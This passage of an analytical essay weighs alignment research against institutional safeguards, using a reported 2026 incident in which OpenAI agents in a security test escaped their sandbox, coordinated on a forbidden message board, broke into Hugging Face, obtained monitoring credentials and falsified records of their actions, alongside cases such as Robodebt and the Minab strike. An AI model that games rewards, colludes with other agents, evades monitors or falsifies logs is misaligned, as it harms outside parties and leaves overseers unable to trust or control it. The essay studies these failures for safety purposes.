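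Some of the critics' evidence that the incident was foreseeable is weak. They cite a talk in which OpenAI's researchers said at a security conference that attackers would soon use collectives of agents. OpenAI gave that talk in August, to explain the incident, so it doesn't show what anyone expected in June. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, made a better argument to Booth. Engineers have long known that sandboxes are insecure, and this one was connected to a service for downloading software, so it was never really sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often keep sensitive systems physically disconnected from the internet.

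The critics' word "conventional" is harder to defend than the rest of their argument. OpenAI handled the compromise of 5 July as a conventional security problem. It closed the hole, revoked the credentials and told the vendor, as most security teams would have recommended. This failed within about a day because the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out, and they found another one. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it also saw the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue at first, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. As with the shuttle's seals, the response followed from the classification. If the responders had classed the July compromise as a problem with the agents' behaviour, they would have had a reason to ask why the agents wanted administrator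 rights at all.

### Behaviour that grew during training

OpenAI traces that behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Some tasks contained mistakes, such as requiring a file the agent couldn't reach or a setting its tools didn't offer. Agents that got round these obstacles by tampering with their surroundings sometimes still earned the reward, which made them more likely to tamper again. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it exactly and received a reward.

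OpenAI reviewed its records and found that this kind of tampering had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI also blames the models' persistence and the agents' readiness to adopt goals from one another.

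The test made the agents' persistence worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned longest were more likely to join the board.

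METR's review independently supports part of this account. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to copy, while METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. Many already had the right answer but believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so attacking another company did not improve their scores.

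This evidence counts against the view that the model's behaviour is a distraction, since agents that notice they are breaking the rules and continue because it seems useful would be dangerous under many different managers. But it doesn't clear the managers, because people at OpenAI wrote the tasks, chose what to reward and decided how closely to watch the results. The Next Web called the finding about training more uncomfortable for OpenAI than anything about security. OpenAI says its training runs are so large and its infrastructure so unstable that it can't easily ensure every task has a proper solution. Critics could reasonably answer that OpenAI decides how large its training runs are.

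### What the outside review left out

METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. The only evidence that it grew during training comes from OpenAI, which chose the training runs to analyse and drew the graphs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI in total. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They therefore couldn't investigate the signs in May, and they learned little about what happened in June. They also agreed not to assess how well the safeguards had worked, how far the compromise had spread, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were.

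They investigated seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. Two of these touch on choices people at OpenAI made. None covers what staff knew or who decided to let the tests continue.

This supports the complaint that safety researchers pay too little attention to organisations, and OpenAI is not solely to blame. METR had earlier published its own proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, and six of the seven questions closely resemble questions in that proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test. So even before OpenAI set any limits, METR's plan was mainly about the agents. METR might answer that it knows how to study models, and that studying managers takes different skills and probably a legal power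 to demand documents. That is reasonable, but the best-known outside review of the incident still did not cover the decisions that the critics think caused it.

Jackson and Ford criticise the arrangement for a different reason. OpenAI, with its financial and institutional interests, chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The investigators never got to question the main model, and there was so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

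METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review, but METR reports that, except where its text notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its findings.

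Even so, the investigators didn't play down the danger. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. Researchers can evidently work closely with a company and still describe its technology as frightening. The investigators didn't have to report on the company's managers, though, so the review can't show whether they would have been as frank about those managers.

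### If the model had been aligned

Alignment alone would almost certainly have prevented this incident, even if OpenAI's staff had made exactly the same decisions. An aligned agent faced with an impossible task would have reported that it couldn't finish, or at least kept trying within the rules. It would have had no reason to use a forbidden message board or look for internet access. The signs seen in May and June would never have appeared, and resuming work on 7 July would have been harmless.

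But nobody at OpenAI could choose an aligned model that July. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, accept that the main danger comes from alignment, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem, and still blame the companies for testing procedures that were "dangerously inadequate". These positions are compatible, because a company runs tests like ExploitGym to find out what a new model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. If the test is safe only when the model is already trustworthy, the company is relying on that trustworthiness before it knows which safeguards the model needs.

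OpenAI would also have had to align more than one model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. On 19 July, agents running on a third model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator rights inside OpenAI. The research model did most of the damage, but any capable model could have found the weaknesses in the test environment.

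When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from one of its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They suggest that the behaviour depended heavily on ordinary choices about the models' setup rather than being a fixed trait, and that someone could have greatly reduced it without new alignment research.

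Even so, 1% may not be low enough. As a rough guide, 1% of the 700 attackers is seven agents. METR traces the main message board, which hundreds of agents later joined, to a single agent. A reduction of that size would help much more if the remaining agents couldn't recruit one another.

### If OpenAI had decided differently

Of all OpenAI's decisions, resuming work on 7 July is the one where a different choice would most clearly have prevented the July break-in, because the intrusion grew out of test runs that started after that date. If OpenAI had kept the tests off until someone could explain what the agents had been doing with the shared service, the agents would not have broken into Hugging Face when they did. OpenAI could have made that choice without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, just by treating the takeover of an internal system as a reason to wait.

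Waiting might only have postponed the trouble, though. A team that spent another week patching known flaws would still have faced agents that were good at finding unknown ones. To contain them reliably, OpenAI would have had to disconnect them from the outside world. It did this on 20 July, when it denied all outbound network access and then removed the shared service from the research environment. OpenAI says its earlier arrangement balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood about the threat, but by 7 July it had good reason to revise that understanding.

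Stopping the run on 27 June would have done less by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs. It would have helped if the halt had led someone to investigate the message board and report it to the people who handled the July compromise.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and seemed to worry only about what an automated scorer might see. However, OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, and the system may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

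An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's tools raised an alert and staff correctly traced it to the agents, but the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This might have changed the June decision even with the old monitoring. The company has also promised to clarify who may pause, isolate or restart an activity in response to misaligned behaviour, which suggests this wasn't clear enough in June.

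Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that these agents were uncontrollable. The way the incident ended supports this. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing who had sent them, and OpenAI stopped the test once it decided to. But control was getting harder. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its sample had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. These falsifications were small trials, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. By 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's network had also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alerts. Managers who rely on such tools can't make good decisions for long if agents can interfere with the tools. Better decisions would probably have contained this model in early July, but a more capable model might leave less time to act.

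An earlier decision might also have changed the model. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. If the team that noticed both in May had got them closed, later training would have given the agents fewer chances to practise using them and be rewarded for it. The inaction that OpenAI's critics describe may therefore have partly caused the model's misalignment. The size of this effect depends on how much the model learned after 26 May. OpenAI's training records might show this, but METR's investigation did not cover them.

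## Decisions in the organisations that use AI

OpenAI built the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it could have changed the model as well as the test. Most organisations that use AI didn't build it and can't retrain it, but they still decide what task to give it, what data to feed it, who checks its output, how long they have to check it, and who is responsible for mistakes. These choices can make the same system safe in one place and harmful in another. For example, software that compares voices does little damage if an exam board uses it to pick out recordings for an expert to hear, but a great deal if a government cancels people's visas because of its results, as Britain's did.

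### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. Hoffmann found six ways in which using AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200 cases. The harm is intentional in the first three rows of the table and unintentional in the last three.

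| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm that the developer didn't intend | Forum users faked hateful speech in celebrities' voices |
| Attacks | Someone tampers with a system or tricks it | Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards to obtain instructions for crimes |
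| AI failure | A system makes errors, breaks down or shows bias | A risk score in American courts wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch a system's errors don't | Staff confirmed doubtful accusations of cheating in a language test |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where an organisation uses it | Scheduling software gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

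AI failure was by far the most common category, with 89 of the 200 sampled cases. This is a difficulty for critics who focus mainly on organisations, since more accurate systems would have prevented many of those cases. Hoffmann instead takes the figure as a sign that organisations keep using AI for jobs it can't yet do reliably.

Both readings fit a case from Arkansas, where a state programme used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. Better software would have avoided the mistake. But even though recipients had been complaining, neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

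The sample can't show how common each mechanism is in the world. Journalists prefer striking stories, so Hoffmann thinks the database may have too few cases of integration harm. Whether harm was intended also depends on what developers and deployers knew, and outsiders rarely have records of that. Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintended unless there was evidence otherwise, which probably makes some reckless organisations look merely unlucky.

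### When human oversight fails

The British visa case began with ETS, a testing organisation that ran an English test for immigrants. It used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the test, and two members of staff had to agree before it declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, when they could have concluded that the software was broken. The government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

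A rule that two people must agree is a strong safeguard if they judge independently. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm one innocent recording in ten, two independent reviewers would both wrongly confirm about one in a hundred. If both just follow the software, they will make the same mistakes and the second reviewer adds nothing. Hoffmann suspects that something like this happened, because people tend to think a machine's output is more objective than it is and rarely move far from the first answer they see. A test of the software could have measured how often it was wrong, but not how readily the staff would accept its output.

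Reviewers can also have good reasons not to overrule a system. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says that the score should inform decisions, not determine them. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing certain drugs, and some states let the police see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore rely heavily on the score, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medicine they need. Making the score more accurate would help some of these patients, but doctors who disagreed with it would be just as afraid to overrule it.

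The organisation that uses the system isn't always to blame. America's road-safety regulator investigated crashes of cars with driver-assistance software and found many in which the software handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do much. The regulator partly blamed the manufacturers' designs, which made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention.

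The evidence for training reviewers as a remedy is mixed. Hoffmann cites studies in which people who knew little about AI relied on it too much, while people who knew more distrusted it so much that their decisions got worse. Explaining the system's output to users has also sometimes increased their bias.

### Systems that work and still do harm

Integration harm is even harder to detect by testing the model, because the model may be working correctly. In 2016 Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire. A 2024 evaluation found that it had led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. As a result, officers set off later for emergency calls, arrived later and were less likely to arrest anyone. A detector with no false alarms could have had the same effect, because the harm came from sending the same number of officers to more places.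 Hiring more officers or responding to fewer alerts would have helped without any change to the software.

Starbucks' software successfully matched shifts to the number of customers it predicted, but staff got their shifts at short notice, and their hours and pay varied a lot from week to week. Starbucks could probably have learned about this problem by asking a few baristas. Hoffmann recommends that organisations assess such effects before they adopt a system and consult the people it will affect.

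Sometimes an organisation asks a system to predict the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues discuss an algorithm that was supposed to find the patients who most needed extra care, and that used the cost of their past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend much less on health care than others with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers had been worried about bias and still didn't notice. Checking how well it predicted costs wouldn't have revealed the problem.

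### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the attackers had aimed at the school building. According to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the nearby military compound. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally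 binding.

American officials have also said that the campaign relied on AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military used the Maven Smart System, a program supplied by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. This does not establish that Maven played any part in the choice of the school.

The Pentagon's own inquiry should answer that question, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site. By June the government had admitted only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence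 tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

Explanations of the mistake therefore come mostly from anonymous officials. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation, but its headline overstates AI's role. The officials described AI as one of several causes.

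The claim about outdated intelligence has the best support because part of it doesn't depend on anonymous sources. American databases listed the whole compound as a military site. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.

The warnings that press reports describe as ignored may never have reached the people choosing targets. According to Bloomberg, an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, and it happened years before anyone used AI to plan this war.

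The evidence that the military relied too much on AI is the most disputed. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven did in minutes work that had taken hours, and that some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. But officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably a common human error. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti much the same for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

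Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as a sign that the company had left a gap. The addition is weak evidence of blame, because good companies also improve their products after an accident, and American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence.

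Even if the denial is entirely true, the military may still have failed. If Palantir didn't think Maven was supposed to catch bad intelligence, and some of the staff who used it thought it was, then perhaps nobody was checking the intelligence. The organisation that uses a tool is responsible for making sure its staff know what the tool doesn't check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

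The military had also removed people who might have noticed the school. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon, on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders, had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%. The team at the command responsible for Iran went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked at once and so had longer for each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, still told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

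A better-aligned Maven would probably not have saved the school if it had worked from the same records and nobody had set it up to check them, though a more capable system might have. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. A technical fix may therefore exist, but the military would have had to choose to use it.

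AI may also have contributed only by making the campaign faster. Old records can lead to a bad strike without any AI, and human error alone led an American warship to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. But if a fixed share of records is wrong, an army that hits ten times as many targets will make ten times as many mistakes, and more if its staff have less time to check. Commanders are responsible for deciding how fast to go, and the developers of an AI model may not know how an army uses it. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran.

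### Robodebt

Unlike Minab, Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, has had a full public inquiry. It involved no AI in the modern sense, because no part of it learned from data. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used a computer program to compare people's yearly income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the program divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

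A person might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other six. The program would count this as A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year. The person would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they had truthfully reported earning nothing, and would get a bill for the benefits.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches. Under Robodebt most of that checking disappeared, and people had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way didn't fit the law, but the proposal to cabinet left out the need for new legislation. In July 2023, the royal commission on the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

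The case supports the claim that organisations' choices cause harm, since the program did exactly what officials wanted. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because a clerk could have made the same calculation by hand. However, a clerk could not have done this for 433,000 people, and might have asked why the figures looked odd. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more AI, as the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, but much of the damage came from harsh rules that made parents repay a whole year's benefits over a small error.

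### Someone responsible in every organisation

In 2026, a proposal circulated in the AI safety community that every organisation that adopts AI should have a particular person responsible for the AI's safety. Supporters argue that nobody can finish the safety work before a system leaves its developer, because safety depends on how the system fits its surroundings. A bank that hires another company to manage a risk is still accountable for that risk. Supporters are answering the many safety researchers who assume they can do the most good at frontier developers.

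Critics point to older industries. Airlines have their own safety managers, although Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft, and hospitals report faults in the devices they buy. Guidance that American regulators issued to banks in 2011, after the financial crisis, is probably the closest parallel. It made each bank responsible for the risk that a financial model was wrong or that staff misused it, even if the bank had bought the model. It also called for "effective challenge", in which informed people who hadn't built the model look for its faults. A bank that relied little on models could do less of this.

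The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those for scoring loan applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act doesn't cover military uses, so it would not apply to a system like Maven.

In a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals by the privacy association IAPP and the company Credo AI, about 77% of organisations were already working on AI governance. Roughly half of the people doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. They may write good policies but still not notice that a piece of software has flagged 97% of its recordings.

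The proposal would have helped in some of these cases, if the person responsible had enough power. One capable person at ETS with access to the totals could have stopped the visa scandal. But lawyers saw the problem with Robodebt, and the government went ahead anyway. The Pentagon had an office for preventing civilian harm until its leaders cut it. Appointing someone does little if their superiors can ignore the advice or abolish the job. In the older industries, regulators made that harder. Hoffmann also wants complaint procedures in which a person reviews the system's decision, which would give power to the people it has harmed. In Arkansas, such a procedure might have found the error without a lawsuit.

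### Whether these harms can be corrected

Some researchers worry most about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or switch off powerful AI systems. They can accept that deployers do grave harm and still argue that the harm is limited, because it falls on the people one organisation deals with, and courts, journalists and voters can still stop it. Australia ended Robodebt, refunded the money and held an inquiry, and other governments can learn from it. After a loss of control, there might be nobody left who could do any of this.

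Hoffmann's data can't refute this argument, because a database of past incidents can't contain a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. The report finds that the risk of harm has "to date" had little to do with how capable a model is, since many of its cases involve simple, single-purpose software. The report also appeared in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, which much weaker agents could hardly have carried out.

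Calling these harms "correctable" can make them sound milder than they are. Two mothers told the Robodebt commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and a refund can't undo those deaths. Correction also depends on institutions wanting to find out what went wrong. The Pentagon has kept its findings on Minab to itself for months, so other armies can't learn from them. Harms may also be less bounded, because one flaw can affect thousands of organisations at once if they use the same model, and a military mistake can start or widen a war.

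People can stop some harms from AI but not others, which is a good reason for some researchers to specialise in the harms that people can't stop. It is a weaker reason to neglect the organisations that deploy AI, because the two kinds of work mostly need different people. A hospital that asks one of its doctors to monitor a diagnostic tool takes nobody away from alignment research, though a foundation that pays for the doctor's time might otherwise have spent the money on that research.

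## Whether better institutions could replace alignment work

Casper, who complained that much of the AI safety community acts as if alignment were enough, thinks even people who worry mainly about catastrophe should put institutions first. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he estimated the chance of doom from AI at 5% to 10% and said this was high enough to make preventing it the top priority, but he thinks many of his colleagues are trying to prevent it in the wrong way.

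### Casper's argument

The argument that Casper published in March 2025 has roughly four steps:

1. Alignment makes an AI system serve the goals of the people who operate it.
2. That is enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from systemic effects, and if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible.
3. Neither condition is likely to hold.
4. The AI safety community should therefore put institutions ahead of alignment.

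Systemic effects are harms caused by many people's combined choices, with no single culprit. Casper mainly fears that people will gradually lose economic and political power as society hands more work to AI. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

On the second condition, Casper argues that powerful AI will either be controlled by one group or spread to many. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, since no country managed to dominate the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. If the technology spreads, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and alignment would only make their systems more obedient.

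Nuclear technology is also his main example of why it isn't enough for a technology to obey its owners. Power stations and bombs reliably do what their owners want, so the technical problem is close to solved. People still live with the threat of nuclear war because of how states behave.

The comparison is good evidence for the second step, because it shows that a technology can do what its owners want and still endanger everyone. It is weaker evidence about how much alignment research to do, because bombs have no goals and don't try to escape. If bombs sometimes launched themselves, people would want better engineering as well as better diplomacy.

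The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Seat belts aren't enough to make driving safe either, but that is no reason to give them a low priority. To support the fourth step, Casper also claims that existing alignment methods are probably good enough and that improving them can do harm.

Better alignment can do harm because it makes AI more useful. Companies can sell a model sooner if it does what customers ask, which speeds up development. A model that follows instructions well is also more useful to criminals. Casper also thinks alignment research gives companies an excuse to build whatever they like, since they can describe the danger as a technical problem they are working to solve.

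In the interview he added an argument based on the Jevons paradox. More efficient steam engines burned less coal for the same work, but they were so much cheaper to run that people used them more and total coal consumption rose. Similarly, if better alignment halved the risk of each AI deployment and companies responded by deploying three times as many systems, the total risk would rise by half.

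Whether this happens depends on how strongly companies respond. Casper says it seems very plausible but offers no measurements. Air travel is a counterexample, because airlines carry several times as many passengers as in the 1970s and far fewer people die in crashes.

Casper's priorities in 2025 were stronger government capacity, more transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters. By June 2026 he had gone further, telling Shapira that he would probably press a button to halt research on aligning systems smarter than people. He exempted work that removes dangerous abilities from models, which he does himself. He also supports slowing AI development, which is consistent with halting alignment research because nobody needs a method for aligning superhuman systems if nobody builds them. But if the slowdown failed, people would build those systems without knowing how to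 align them.

### Safety outside the model

Casper drew on *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the technology-policy scholars who see only a limited role for alignment. They argued that in most cases nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached, which an honest colleague could also write. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to, so a developer can't reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails at all. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside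 the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They also think a company can spot a criminal from hundreds of requests on one account more easily than a model can judge each request alone.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. They also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured agreed. Many developers block all nudity anyway, because they lose little by it. Whether to put a defence inside the model depends partly on how many innocent uses it would block.

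The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). His main argument was that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models isn't useless.

Casper describes a case in which one company's safeguards worked but made little difference, because they covered only its own model. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which generated realistic images. The company had filtered the training data, blocked harmful requests and banned abusive accounts, and Casper has never found a community that regularly used the model to make fake pornography of real people. In August another developer released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download and whose training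 data included a lot of pornography. People built on it, and fake pornography of real people is now easy to make.

In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the engineer Jeffrey Snover gives the example of an app that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The app can't do anything else, however intelligent its model is, because the engineer made it safe by building it that way. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, where Snover is a fellow, summarises his advice as "Stop waiting for AI to be safe."

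That advice works best when a system has very few possible outputs. Companies pay for agents because they can write code, use tools and search for information, and each of those abilities is a possible way out of the system meant to contain them. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a service they needed for their work.

The phishing argument is also weaker for agents like these. It depends on the model lacking information, but most of the agents METR examined recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. The incident doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote mainly about misuse and said their argument applied less strongly to other failures, but it does make their essay a poor basis for dismissing alignment research in general.

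### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who called Casper's complaint circular, also disputed that alignment researchers think alignment is enough. He said that practically every one he could think of talked about governance and competition between companies. He asked Casper to name someone who held the view Casper was attacking, and suggested Anthropic's chief executive as a possible example, whom he was happy to disown. Earlier statements by researchers give Byrnes's claim some support. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) told an audience that AI safety is "not purely a technical problem", because safety is expensive and companies have too little incentive to pay for something that benefits everyone.

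Casper answered that he cared about what people do, and that most researchers working on oversight, interpretability and deception act as if alignment were enough. But working on alignment is weak evidence that a researcher believes it is enough, since people can specialise in one problem and still think others need solving. If the complaint is about how the field divides its effort, counts of staff and grants are better evidence than any one researcher's job.

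Byrnes mainly objected that alignment is still necessary. Without it, companies would eventually know how to build very capable systems that don't care whether people live or die. Building them would be extremely profitable until something went wrong, and more and more people would learn how. To avoid extinction, Byrnes argued, people must either never build such systems, or both find an adequate way to make them safe and get everyone concerned to use it. Byrnes thinks all three are very hard.

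Byrnes drew a comparison with research on dangerous viruses. Laboratories rated BSL-4 have the strictest containment. Byrnes complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studied potential pandemic viruses under the much weaker BSL-2 rules, but did not conclude that inventing BSL-4 had been a waste of time. Some people should make strict containment cheaper and easier to use while others press laboratories to adopt it, argue against the riskiest experiments or try to stop bioterrorists, and no group has to stop for the others to succeed.

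Casper agreed that it is good that strict containment exists, and said he had nothing against alignment solutions, only against how much frontier companies focused on them. But he disagreed outright about necessity, saying that existing methods were more likely than not already good enough.

Byrnes found this coherent but thought Casper should have written two posts, one with the good news that alignment is easy and one with the bad news that institutions are failing. Byrnes rejected the claim that alignment is easy but would have agreed with the post about institutions. Separating the two claims helps because the weakness of institutions alone gives readers no reason to think that alignment research can stop.

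### A model with two factors

The second half of Byrnes's alternative, in which people do build very capable AI, can be written as a product:

chance of safety = chance that an adequate method exists × chance that organisations follow it if it does

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the first chance is 0.5 and the second is 0.2. The chance of safety is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The table shows how this result changes when one or both factors change.

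| Change | Method exists | Organisations follow it | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Better methods | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Better organisations | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Better organisations, but methods fall behind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Better methods that are also easier to use | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.156 |
| Better methods that make companies bolder | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.096 |

Raising the organisational factor by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the chance of safety, while raising the technical factor by 0.1 adds only 0.02. Improving one factor helps more when the other is high, so extra effort should go to the weaker factor until the two are about equal. This supports Casper's view that institutions need more work.

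The criticism doesn't support giving up on alignment. If no adequate method exists, the chance of safety is zero however responsible the organisations are. Perfect organisations would raise the overall chance only to 0.5. Methods can also fall behind as AI becomes more capable. In the fourth row, organisations improve but researchers neglect the methods, and the world ends up slightly less safe than before.

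The order of priorities also depends on cost and the chance of success. In this example, better organisations add two and a half times as much safety as better methods, so alignment research would be better value if the organisational improvement cost more than two and a half times as much. If the money for better organisations went on a campaign for a law with a one in three chance of passing, the expected benefit would be about 0.017, slightly less than the 0.02 from research that was certain to succeed.

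The last two rows treat the factors as dependent. Byrnes wants containment that is cheap and convenient, so that more laboratories will use it. If alignment works like that, a better method also improves what organisations do, and research comes out slightly ahead. Casper's argument from the Jevons paradox instead assumes that companies take more risks when they have better methods, in which case progress on alignment can leave everyone worse off. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, though studying how companies changed their safeguards after earlier technical advances would be a start.

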